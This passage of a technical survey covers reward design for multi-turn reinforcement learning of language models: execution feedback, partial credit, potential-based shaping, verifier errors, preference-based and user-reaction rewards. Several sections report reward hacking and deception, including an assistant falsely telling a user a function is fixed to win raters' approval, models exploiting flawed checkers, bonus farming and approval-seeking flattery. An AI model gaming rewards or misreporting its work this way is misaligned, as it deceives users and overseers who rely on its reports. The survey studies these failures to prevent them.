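RLEF gives the model a detailed report but still trains it on a single number per turn. *MURPHY* (2025) keeps the loop of attempts and reports, replaces PPO with GRPO, and credits a failed program when the report on it leads to a successful repair. On HumanEval, it beat the strongest competing multi-turn method by up to 6.2 percentage points when models had three attempts. The comparison did not include RLEF because rerunning it would have taken too much compute.

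Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, turn the report itself into the training signal. Their method, SDPO, lets the model answer a question $x$, collects feedback $f$, and then has the same model recompute the probability of every token in its original answer $y$ with the feedback in its context. The advantage of a token is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

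where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before that token. Suppose the assistant gave the wrong index in the median function a probability of 0.6, and only 0.15 once it has seen "expected 2.5, got 3.5". That token gets an advantage of about −1.39. Tokens that the report has no bearing on get advantages near zero, whereas GRPO would lower the probability of the whole answer equally.

On 131 recent programming contest problems, SDPO brought an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 48.8% accuracy, against 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the generated answers. Hübotter and colleagues also varied the feedback the model saw when it re-evaluated its answers. After 60 training steps, the model reached 39.9% with only the sandbox's output, 42.6% with only a successful answer from the same group, and 48.3% with both, so the error messages contained information that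 a correct solution did not. But the private tests were only partly held out, because the public tests were a random half of them.

SDPO depends on the model's ability to learn from a report in its context. On a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Model size is not the only condition. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to a 120-billion-parameter model that wrote GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. Accuracy was lower with execution feedback (26.3%) than without it (30.4%). The reward in that task already had many levels, so the reports may have added less information.

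Reports also take time to produce. GPU kernels compile slowly, unlike the short Python programs in most of this research, so *LEAP* (2026) saves computation by reserving extra attempts for harder tasks. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) has the model predict what its program will print and uses the prediction in place of a real report. This saves a run, but the prediction may be wrong, like the invented "8 passed". Its training starts with real execution results.

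### Pass/fail or partial credit

A pass/fail reward gives a repair that passes seven of eight tests the same score as one that passes none. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed distinguishes the two, but it can also reward doing nothing. The original median function already works on lists of odd length, so if six of the eight tests use such lists, a model that returns the function unchanged receives a reward of 0.75.

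*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trade-off in rewarding replies to instructions with several requirements. The method turns each instruction into a checklist, has a language model judge each item, and uses the share of satisfied items as the reward. For example, if an instruction asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of a certain word, a reply that breaks only the last rule gets 2/3. Averaging many judgments reduces noise if their errors are not strongly correlated, but it also gives incomplete replies some reward.

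They derive a condition under which the checklist gives a better training update for a failing reply than one overall verdict:

$$\big(1 - q' + \alpha' \Delta\big)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - q$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the overall judge correctly rejects a failing reply, and $q'$ is the chance that the item judge correctly rejects an unsatisfied item. $\alpha'$ measures how well the item judge separates satisfied from unsatisfied items, and $\Delta$ is the share of items the failing reply satisfies. Suppose there are ten items and the item judge is right 90% of the time, so $\alpha' = 0.8$. For a reply that satisfies two items, the condition holds if the overall judge would wrongly accept at least about 9% of such replies. For a reply that satisfies nine, the threshold is about 70%. Partial credit is therefore safest for replies that are far from complete and riskiest for those that miss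 a single important requirement.

In experiments, checklist rewards raised scores by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Fixed rules score IFEval, so the gain reflects better instruction following rather than agreement with a learned judge, though it doesn't show that people liked the replies better.

#### Exact match in small search agents

In September 2026, Jayadas and colleagues found that rewarding exact matches was not the best way to increase them in a small model. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters, to answer questions that require several linked facts, and varied only the reward, comparing three versions. Exact match gives 1 if the answer is the same as a reference answer word for word, after minor normalisation, and 0 otherwise. Token-F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's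 words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Marie Curie", the answer "Curie" scores 0 under exact match and about 0.67 under token-F1. The third reward was token-F1 with a floor of 0.1 for answers that were wrong but correctly formatted.

They ran each reward with three random seeds and tested the models on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks. The untrained model scored 0.092 on exact match. The scores in the table come from each run's best checkpoint in the first 180 training steps. The last column gives the share of attempts at multi-step questions that ended without an answer.

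| Training reward | Mean exact match | Range over seeds | Attempts without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.271 | 0.249–0.301 | 22.8% |
| Token-F1 | 0.305 | 0.283–0.318 | 12.7% |
| Token-F1 with format floor | 0.307 | 0.292–0.322 | 5.0% |

Exact match came last with every seed, probably because GRPO compares the rewards of attempts within a group. Early in training, under 5% of answers were exact matches, and each group had five attempts. If every attempt had a 5% chance of success, all five would fail 77% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. Token-F1 still gives a nearly right answer a higher reward than a useless one. Jayadas and colleagues did not record the spread of rewards within groups, so this explanation is a hypothesis. Larger groups might solve the problem as well as a finer reward would.

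The model trained on exact match did not give much worse answers. Among finished attempts with two searches, it was right most often. It scored lower overall because it more often reached the 8,192-token limit. An attempt that reaches the limit scores 0, so the limit acts as a hidden length penalty. Under token-F1, a partly correct answer scores higher than an attempt that is cut off. Under exact match, both usually score 0, so training does less to encourage stopping. In the longest token-F1 run, searches per question fell from 6.6 to 3.4, although the reward had no length term.

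The format floor also meant that a rising reward curve could reflect better formatting instead of better answers. In one seed, it produced the highest training reward of the three, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches in training, 20.5%, because well-formatted wrong answers still earned 0.1.

The experiment used one small model and three seeds, and the researchers chose the checkpoints on the same questions they reported. If reward made no difference, exact match would still come last in all three seeds by chance one time in 27. At the end of each run, exact match came last in only two of the three. Jayadas and colleagues also cite an experiment on models with at least 3 billion parameters in which plain token-F1 did worse than exact match, because the models stopped giving final answers. The result is a good reason to test the reward on small models, but it isn't a general argument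 against exact match.

### Step rewards that keep the best policy

Another way to get more signal is to reward progress during an attempt. This is safe when each step can be judged independently of the others. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, score each program separately and argue that this is enough for code, because a model can go from any wrong program to a correct one in a single turn. An assistant that has overwritten the only copy of a file cannot recover this way.

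Bonuses for progress can also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the assistant gets 0.1 whenever a failing test starts to pass. It could repeatedly break and repair the function, collecting the bonus with each repair. Similarly, a system learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for moving toward its goal and learned to ride in circles. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts, and that even a bonus given only once can change which attempts score best.

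Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, that estimates how promising a state is. Then add to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ the amount

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an attempt with $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

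$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential of the final state is zero, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains. The policy has no influence on its starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

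Let the potential be the share of tests that pass, with $\gamma = 1$. The broken median function passes four of eight tests, so the assistant starts at 0.5. An edit that passes seven tests earns a bonus of 0.375, and another that passes all eight earns 0.125. When the episode ends, the potential drops to zero, which subtracts 1. The bonuses total −0.5, the same as for an assistant that breaks the function completely and gives up, so which attempt earns more still depends on the tests at the end. Breaking and repairing the function repeatedly adds nothing, since each loss cancels the next gain.

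It is easy to forget that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) lists this as the only requirement on the potential when episodes have a finite length. Without it, the assistant that stops at seven of eight tests keeps a net bonus of 0.375, so the reward again includes partial credit.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change other than potential-based shaping or rescaling the whole reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. RLEF's −0.2 for invalid code is therefore not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, though no good solution needs invalid code. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the potential formula to RLHF. A KL penalty causes no difficulty there when $\gamma = 1$, because the bonuses shift the objective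 for each prompt by a constant.

The guarantee covers the best policy but not the speed of learning. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several standard algorithms, adding potential-based bonuses has the same effect on learning as using the potential as the initial estimate of each state's value. A good estimate speeds up learning, while a bad one slows it because the algorithm has to correct it. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow. The bonuses have no effect in the basic form of GRPO, which gives each attempt one total reward. All attempts in a group start from the same prompt, so the bonuses shift every total by the same $-\Phi(s_1)$, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Potential-based shaping can help only if the algorithm uses the rewards of individual steps.

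### When the verifier is wrong

All of this assumes that the check is right. To test how often it is, Tao and colleagues collected 750 answers from three models to 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check, for instance because of their format. They compared several checkers on precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that are accepted.

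| Checker | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule (math_reward, from the training library verl) | 97.5% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Symbolic rule (math_verify, from verl) | 100.0% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Symbolic rule (Math-Verify library) | 96.1% | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| Language model trained to verify answers | 89.3% | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Learned scorer, accepting scores of 1 or more | 67.7% | 91.7% | 46.4% |
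| Learned scorer, accepting scores of 3 or more | 72.7% | 84.2% | 33.5% |
| Learned scorer, accepting scores of 5 or more | 76.6% | 73.8% | 23.9% |
| Learned scorer, accepting scores of 7 or more | 78.5% | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The percentages imply that about 386 of the 750 answers were correct. The strict rule accepted about 39 of the correct answers and one wrong one. The learned scorer, at its loosest threshold, accepted about 354 correct answers but also 169 wrong ones. This scorer is a reward model for mathematics, so its errors are about correctness, not human preference. Tao and colleagues used the comparison to motivate HERO, a training method that combines both kinds of check.

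These problems were chosen for their difficulty, so the recall figures are lower than usual. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, gives an average recall of 86% to 93% for rule-based checkers in mathematics, with at least 99% precision. On general science questions, recall falls to between 35% and 58%. Settings also affect the results. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

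Tests for code usually err in the other direction, because a wrong program can pass every test written for it. The original tests of MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected, and about half of the programs that reviewers inspected were actually wrong. Training on such tests raised the measured reward by 8.37 points but accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20.

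#### Random and systematic errors

Which checker is best for training depends on the kind of error. Suppose first that errors are random. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that a wrong answer earns the reward and $\rho^-$ the chance that a correct answer doesn't. The average reward is then $1 - \rho^-$ for correct answers and $\rho^+$ for wrong ones, and the gap between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

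GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the gap drives learning. When $J$ is positive but small, the model learns slowly. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. $J$ is about 0.10 for the strict rule in the table, 0.45 for the learned scorer at its loosest threshold, and 0.68 for verl's symbolic rule. If all their errors were random, even the loose scorer would train the model better than the strict rule.

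Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed. The Qwen2.5 results need some caution, because random rewards also raised the score of the math version of Qwen2.5 by 21.4 points, perhaps as a result of the model having already seen the benchmark.

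Real checkers make systematic errors that depend on some property of the answer, and a model can learn that property. When a checker rejected correct answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese. Wrong acceptances are more dangerous than wrong rejections. When a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Developers therefore worry more about the loose scorer's 169 wrong acceptances than about the strict rule's 347 wrong rejections, even though the loose scorer has a higher $J$.

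A more accurate checker does not always produce a much better model. One answer checker was far more accurate than Math-Verify, but training with it improved results by only 0.8 points. Another method used less compute and improved results more. A small language model rechecked only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. Such a model can still accept wrong answers, and the experiment did not measure how often this happened.

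Checkers' errors also change during training, because the model's answers change. One checker without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. For agents that operate software or websites over many steps, Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checks but no studies of how the checks' errors affect training.

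## How human preferences score whole interactions

A test suite checks the repaired median function but not how the assistant repaired it. A person could judge the whole attempt, including the commands, test reports, edits and messages to the user. In ordinary RLHF, developers could easily decide what to show raters because a prompt and a reply fit on one screen. After thirty tool calls, a developer has to choose between showing raters only the last message and paying them to read a long log.

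### What raters see

Suppose two attempts to fix a median function both leave it crashing on an empty list. In one, the assistant reruns the tests and tells the user that seven of eight pass. In the other, it skips the rerun and tells the user that the function is fixed. A rater who reads only the closing messages will probably prefer the false message, and a reward model trained on such choices pushes the policy toward skipping the tests.

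Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe this problem mathematically. The rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges accordingly. Ordinary RLHF then learns the score

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

Here $s$ is everything that happened, $o$ is the part the rater sees, $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability the rater gives to history $s'$ after seeing $o$, and $G$ is the true value of a history. Suppose a working function is worth 1 and a broken one 0. If a confident false report leads the rater to give the function a 0.8 probability of working, that report scores 0.8 and an honest one scores 0, even though both attempts left the same broken code. Lang and colleagues prove that when the history fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that maximizes this score but not true value must inflate the rater's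 estimate of its work, sacrifice real value to make a good impression, or both.

The obvious remedy is to show raters the whole interaction. For *OSReward* (2026), a test of reward models for agents that operate computers, three annotators independently examined every screenshot, thought and action in a run, and disagreements went to a further review. This is expensive, which *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) gives as the reason many researchers use language models as judges instead. Its own judge goes through a run step by step, classifying each step by the subgoal it serves and whether it makes progress.

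Reading the whole log doesn't help much if the rater can only record one verdict on the result. *Annotrace* (2026) gives the example of a multi-agent run that counts as a success because its final answer is correct, regardless of what happened along the way. Its software lets annotators label individual steps. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) compares whole trajectories but builds pairs that differ in planning, error recovery or the handling of unsafe requests, so that a reward model has to account for the process.

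Raters may also judge too early. A user who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat doesn't yet know whether the recommended product is good, so the assistant can earn a high rating by raising expectations. *RLHS* (2025) shows evaluators a simulated outcome of the user's decision before they give feedback. The reward is still a person's satisfaction (or a language model's estimate of it), but it reflects that outcome.

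### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) is an early example of training on human judgments of work done in an environment. GPT-3 used a text-only browser. At each step, it read the question and part of the current page, then issued a command, for example to search Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer that cited the passages it had quoted.

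The model first imitated about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser, mostly to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and Nakano and colleagues trained reward models on roughly 16,000 of these comparisons. Raters saw the passages quoted in each answer and judged the answers on accuracy, coherence and usefulness, but training used only the overall verdict. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model received the reward model's score at the end of each episode and a KL penalty at every token. The web environment provided no reward, so the reward was based purely on human preferences, even though the model acted over many steps.

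The quotations made the raters' job manageable, because checking a claim against a source is easier than researching it from scratch. They also created a weakness, because a search could earn credit only through what it contributed to the final answer. Training therefore favoured passages that raters would find convincing, whether or not they fairly represented the evidence. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in the model's tendency to accept assumptions built into a question.

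Raters preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. They preferred them to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, in a comparison that removed the citations and used new raters with minimal instructions. The model had 175 billion parameters and was not trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred answers selected this way to those of the same model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods added little. Selection may have done better because the web is unpredictable, and a model with 64 attempts can visit many more sites and choose with hindsight. The reward model had also learned mostly from answers by models without reinforcement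 learning, which may have made it easier to exploit during reinforcement learning.

### Comparing conversations instead of turns

A chat has no single end product like WebGPT's cited answer. The simplest way to apply RLHF is to treat every message as a separate reply and ask raters which of two candidates is better. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that raters often cannot know which is better. For example, an assistant that isn't sure what the median of an empty list should be can guess or ask the user. The guess looks more complete, but the value of asking depends on what the user answers and what the assistant does next. Shani and colleagues therefore compare whole conversations.

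The experiment simulated a lesson in which one language model, the teacher, explains a topic to another, the student. The teacher is not told beforehand whether the student learns best from lectures, discussion or hands-on work. The labeling model, Google's Gemini Ultra, compared conversations using written criteria for good teaching. The policy was a T5 model with 770 million or 3 billion parameters. For the single-turn baseline, the labeling model compared two candidate messages by their estimated effect on the rest of the lesson.

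Gemini Ultra preferred lessons from multi-turn RLHF to those from single-turn RLHF 82% of the time with the larger policy, but only 55% of the time with the smaller one. Another baseline showed the labeling model how both lessons continued before it judged a message. A smaller judge still preferred multi-turn RLHF to this baseline 59% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that the labeling model's judgments of a message's value go out of date once training changes how the teacher continues.

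They also tried a method, MTPO, that doesn't assign scores to conversations. A preference model reads two conversations and outputs the probability that one is better. Leaving out the KL penalty, training looks for

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \Pr(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $\Pr(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a conversation from policy $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. The solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. A single score per conversation cannot represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but this objective can. The algorithm approaches the solution by repeatedly comparing conversations from the current policy with each other. Its best version beat multi-turn RLHF in 86% of comparisons with the larger model and 71% with the smaller one.

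Gemini Ultra, rather than a person, supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts for these lessons, so the gains show better agreement with how Gemini applied the criteria. In a second environment, the goal was an outcome, the price at which a simulated dealer sold a car. MTPO learned only from comparisons derived from the prices and averaged 57.1, nearly as much as training on the price itself (58.4). Using comparisons instead of the numerical reward therefore lost little information.

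### Reward models that reason, and rubrics

The reward models described so far read an interaction and output a number directly. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company StepFun, describes one that StepFun used for tasks without a checkable answer. The model compares each reply with a fixed reference reply and outputs its confidence that the new reply is better. StepFun converts this confidence to a Bradley-Terry win rate and uses that as the reward.

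This reward has a fixed midpoint, unlike an ordinary preference score, and 0.5 means a tie with the reference. The reward levels off as the lead grows, so a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives only 0.98. The length penalty is subtracted from the confidence before the conversion. If a long reply loses 0.5 of its lead of 2, its reward drops from 0.88 to 0.82. Replies with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language get zero.

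A judge that reasons can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. For example, it might prefer the correct repair of the median function because it has more comments. StepFun trained the reward model on human preference pairs, and this training alone would give that verdict full reward. StepFun therefore added another model, MetaRM, that lowers the reward when the reasoning is flawed. Adding MetaRM improved scores on every benchmark by 0.5% to 3% over 200 training steps on an internal model.

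Rubrics break the judgment into written criteria that a judge scores one at a time, like the checklists in Dash and colleagues' experiments. A rubric for the repair task might include whether the assistant reran the tests after its last edit, whether it told the user about the empty list, and whether a beginner could follow the explanation. The judge can check the log to see whether the tests were rerun, but has to make a judgment about the beginner. A rubric can mix outcome, process and preference, though it can cover process only if the judge sees the log. StepFun's judge for research reports reads the question, the rubric and the report, so the searches affect the score only through what they added to the report. It marks each criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The middle verdict often disagreed with experts' preferences, so StepFun reduced the three verdicts to two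 reward levels, and training moved toward the experts' preferences faster.

WildBench, a set of 1,024 real user requests with about eleven criteria each, provides the best evidence that rubrics track what people like. Across models, its scores correlate strongly with users' votes on the comparison site Chatbot Arena ($r^2 = 0.94$). But this correlation is across finished models, and the scores may not stay accurate once a policy is trained to maximize them.

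### When the user is the environment

Raters and judges read an interaction after it has happened, but a user takes part in it, so the user's next message is an observation for the model and their reaction can serve as a reward. Whether that reward measures preference or outcome depends on what the user knew when they reacted. A thumbs-up is a preference, because the user has read the reply and liked it. Accepting a suggested line of code is also closer to a preference, even though the editor records it as an event, because the user has usually read the line but not run it. If the line is still there a week later, it has probably passed some tests and a colleague's review, which is better evidence that it works.

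#### Accepted and surviving code

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training on accepted suggestions at Cursor, which makes a code editor. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the user accepts with probability $p$, a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

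so the model does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The benefit to programmers was mainly fewer interruptions.

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, also trains on users' later behaviour. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report a test on live users in which the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. They train with real users because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. At one point, however, the agent learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it didn't write.

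#### Reactions in a chat

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used heart reactions to messages from Meta's chatbot as a training signal. Users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because it correlated with continued use. A 10-percentage-point larger share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. This correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay.

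Users react to one reply at a time, so their reactions don't provide pairs to compare. Han and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of history, to estimate the probability that a user would react with a heart. They used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They varied the weights on these rewards and tested each resulting version on at least a million live prompts.

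| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The replies became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People often give a heart to close a conversation, which explains the goodbyes, some of which came in the middle of a chat. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The heart model was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and rewarding approval can encourage a model to agree with users' mistakes. Every reward here was a learned score of what people liked or approved of, and none measured whether the user had achieved anything.

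#### Simulated users

Live experiments need a product with many users, and an undertrained model could annoy or mislead them. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had GPT-4o-mini play the user instead. The simulated user has a goal $g$ that the assistant cannot see. To score a reply $m$ after the conversation $h$, the method simulates continuations $f$ and averages over them:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R_{\text{ext}} + R_{\text{LLM}} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1)\big]$$

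$R_{\text{ext}}$ is the outcome, such as whether the final code passes its tests. $R_{\text{LLM}}$ is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, which stands in for a user's preference. The last term is a penalty for text the user has to read or write, scaled by $\lambda$.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An untrained model writes one that also converts everything to lower case and drops common words, which the user didn't want. Another reply asks about such choices before writing any code. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the function. The outcome reward gives both replies zero because the function is wrong and the question contains no code. When two more turns are simulated, the question scores much higher because it leads to a correct function.

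Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and compared it with the original, which they tested with and without instructions to ask clarifying questions. The table gives results for the version they trained with DPO on fresh simulations.

| Measure | Original | With instructions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
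| Code: programs that pass the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: engagement, rated by a language model | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Outcomes improved modestly, while the engagement rating rose far more. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but answered 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. Real people took part only in the evaluation. In a study of 201 people writing documents, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model, and the work took 10.4% less time.

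A later experiment casts doubt on simulators of this kind. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages. Language-model judges supplied the reward. In side-by-side comparisons on writing tasks, with 283 participants in all, people chose the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator over the untrained one 51% of the time, no better than chance, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58% of the time.

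Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to how predictable the role-playing model is. Its messages are cooperative and well organised, while real users leave things out and change course. The assistant trained with the role-playing model scored 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that model but 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator. The other assistant scored 88.7 and 82.5 respectively. Wu and colleagues got gains with real people from a role-playing simulator, but they used a larger model, rewarded task outcomes and looked ahead from each reply, any of which could explain the different result. On WildBench's mathematics and coding requests, Suh and colleagues found no significant difference between the two trained assistants, probably because success there depends mostly on correct answers.

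## Adding the two rewards together

The simplest way to train on both a test result and a preference score is to add them, much as Wu and colleagues added a task outcome and an engagement rating in CollabLLM. The sum works with PPO or GRPO without further changes, but someone has to decide how much a passed test should count relative to the preference score. Researchers faced the same choice before language models, when they trained simple control systems on human and environment rewards together.

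### Human reward as guidance

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, used the mountain car task, in which a car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one hill. The environment gives a reward of −1 for every time step until the car gets there, so good and bad pushes earn the same reward at first, although a person watching can tell them apart at once. In their TAMER framework, a trainer presses one button to approve and another to disapprove, and the system fits a model $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's reaction to action $a$ in state $s$.

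Knox and Stone described human reward as rich in information but flawed, because trainers make mistakes and get bored. They considered the environment's reward flawless by definition, since it determines which behaviour is optimal, but said it carried little information. They tested eight ways of giving a finished $\hat H$ to SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm that learns $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total reward still to come after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Four of them clearly helped. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone then compared these four on two tasks.

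| Method | Change to the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Learn from $R(s,a) + \beta \hat H(s,a)$ instead of the environment reward $R(s,a)$ |
| Q augmentation | Use $Q(s,a) + \beta \hat H(s,a)$ in place of $Q(s,a)$, both to choose actions and to update $Q$ |
| Action biasing | Use $Q(s,a) + \beta \hat H(s,a)$ only to choose actions |
| Control sharing | With probability $\min(\beta, 1)$, take the action with the highest $\hat H(s,a)$; otherwise choose as usual |

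The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the human model. It shrank after every episode, except in Q augmentation. In the 2010 experiments it fell by 2% each time, so almost nothing remained after 500 episodes. "Reward shaping" here means a plain sum, without the potential-based form that Ng and colleagues proved leaves the best policy unchanged. Shrinking $\beta$ preserves the best policy instead, because the algorithm ends up learning from the environment reward alone.

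The second task was cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns +1 for every step the pole stays up. A method succeeded fully if it beat both SARSA(λ) alone and the trainer's model alone, over the whole run and at its end. Action biasing and control sharing did so on both tasks. Q augmentation did so on cart pole but scored significantly lower than the other two. Reward shaping helped on mountain car, but on cart pole it made no significant difference even at its best $\beta$. Action biasing and control sharing, which only steer the choice of action, also worked over a wider range of $\beta$.

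Knox and Stone concluded that methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they affected what the algorithm learned from each step. Action biasing steers the car toward moves the trainer likes, but the algorithm still learns the true consequences of those moves. Adding $\hat H$ to the reward changes the consequences it learns. A trainer's approval also reflects the long-term effect of a move, so it resembles $Q$ more than a reward for one step, and an algorithm that adds up approval over many steps counts the same future effects repeatedly. For example, if the trainer's model gave each good push in mountain car +1.5, every such step would earn a net +0.5 at $\beta = 1$, and the car could earn more by rocking in the valley than by reaching the top.

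Adding the two rewards can still work when the human reward is modest. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated off-road robot on the sum of its normalised environment reward and 0.2 times a normalised reward learned from 350 human comparisons. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, up from 67.5%. The size of that gain is uncertain because there were only four test scenes.

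Knox and Stone defined success by the environment reward alone. They treated human reward as "guidance but not an objective" and wanted its influence to fade. RLHF makes human judgment part of the objective. If the preference reward faded out during training, only the tests would determine the reward, and a tidy repair of the median function would earn no more than an unreadable one. The same would be true if the assistant were steered toward well-written replies but rewarded only for passing the tests. The finding that sums are a weak way to speed up learning therefore doesn't rule out adding the rewards when both are goals.

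### The price of a passed test

For a language model, the usual weighted sum is

$$r(x,y) = \alpha\, r_{\text{env}}(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{pref}}(x,y)$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the environment reward. This matches the sum in the combined objective, with $w = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$, apart from an overall factor that GRPO divides out. As *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes, the weights determine how far a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. With a test reward of 0 or 1, passing is worth $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ points of preference. At $\alpha = 0.2$ it is worth a quarter of a point, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ a full point.

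Suppose GRPO samples four repairs of the median function. Repair A works but is terse and unreadable, and B works and has a clear explanation. C is broken but has a charming explanation, and D is broken and terse. The preference scores lie between 0 and 1.

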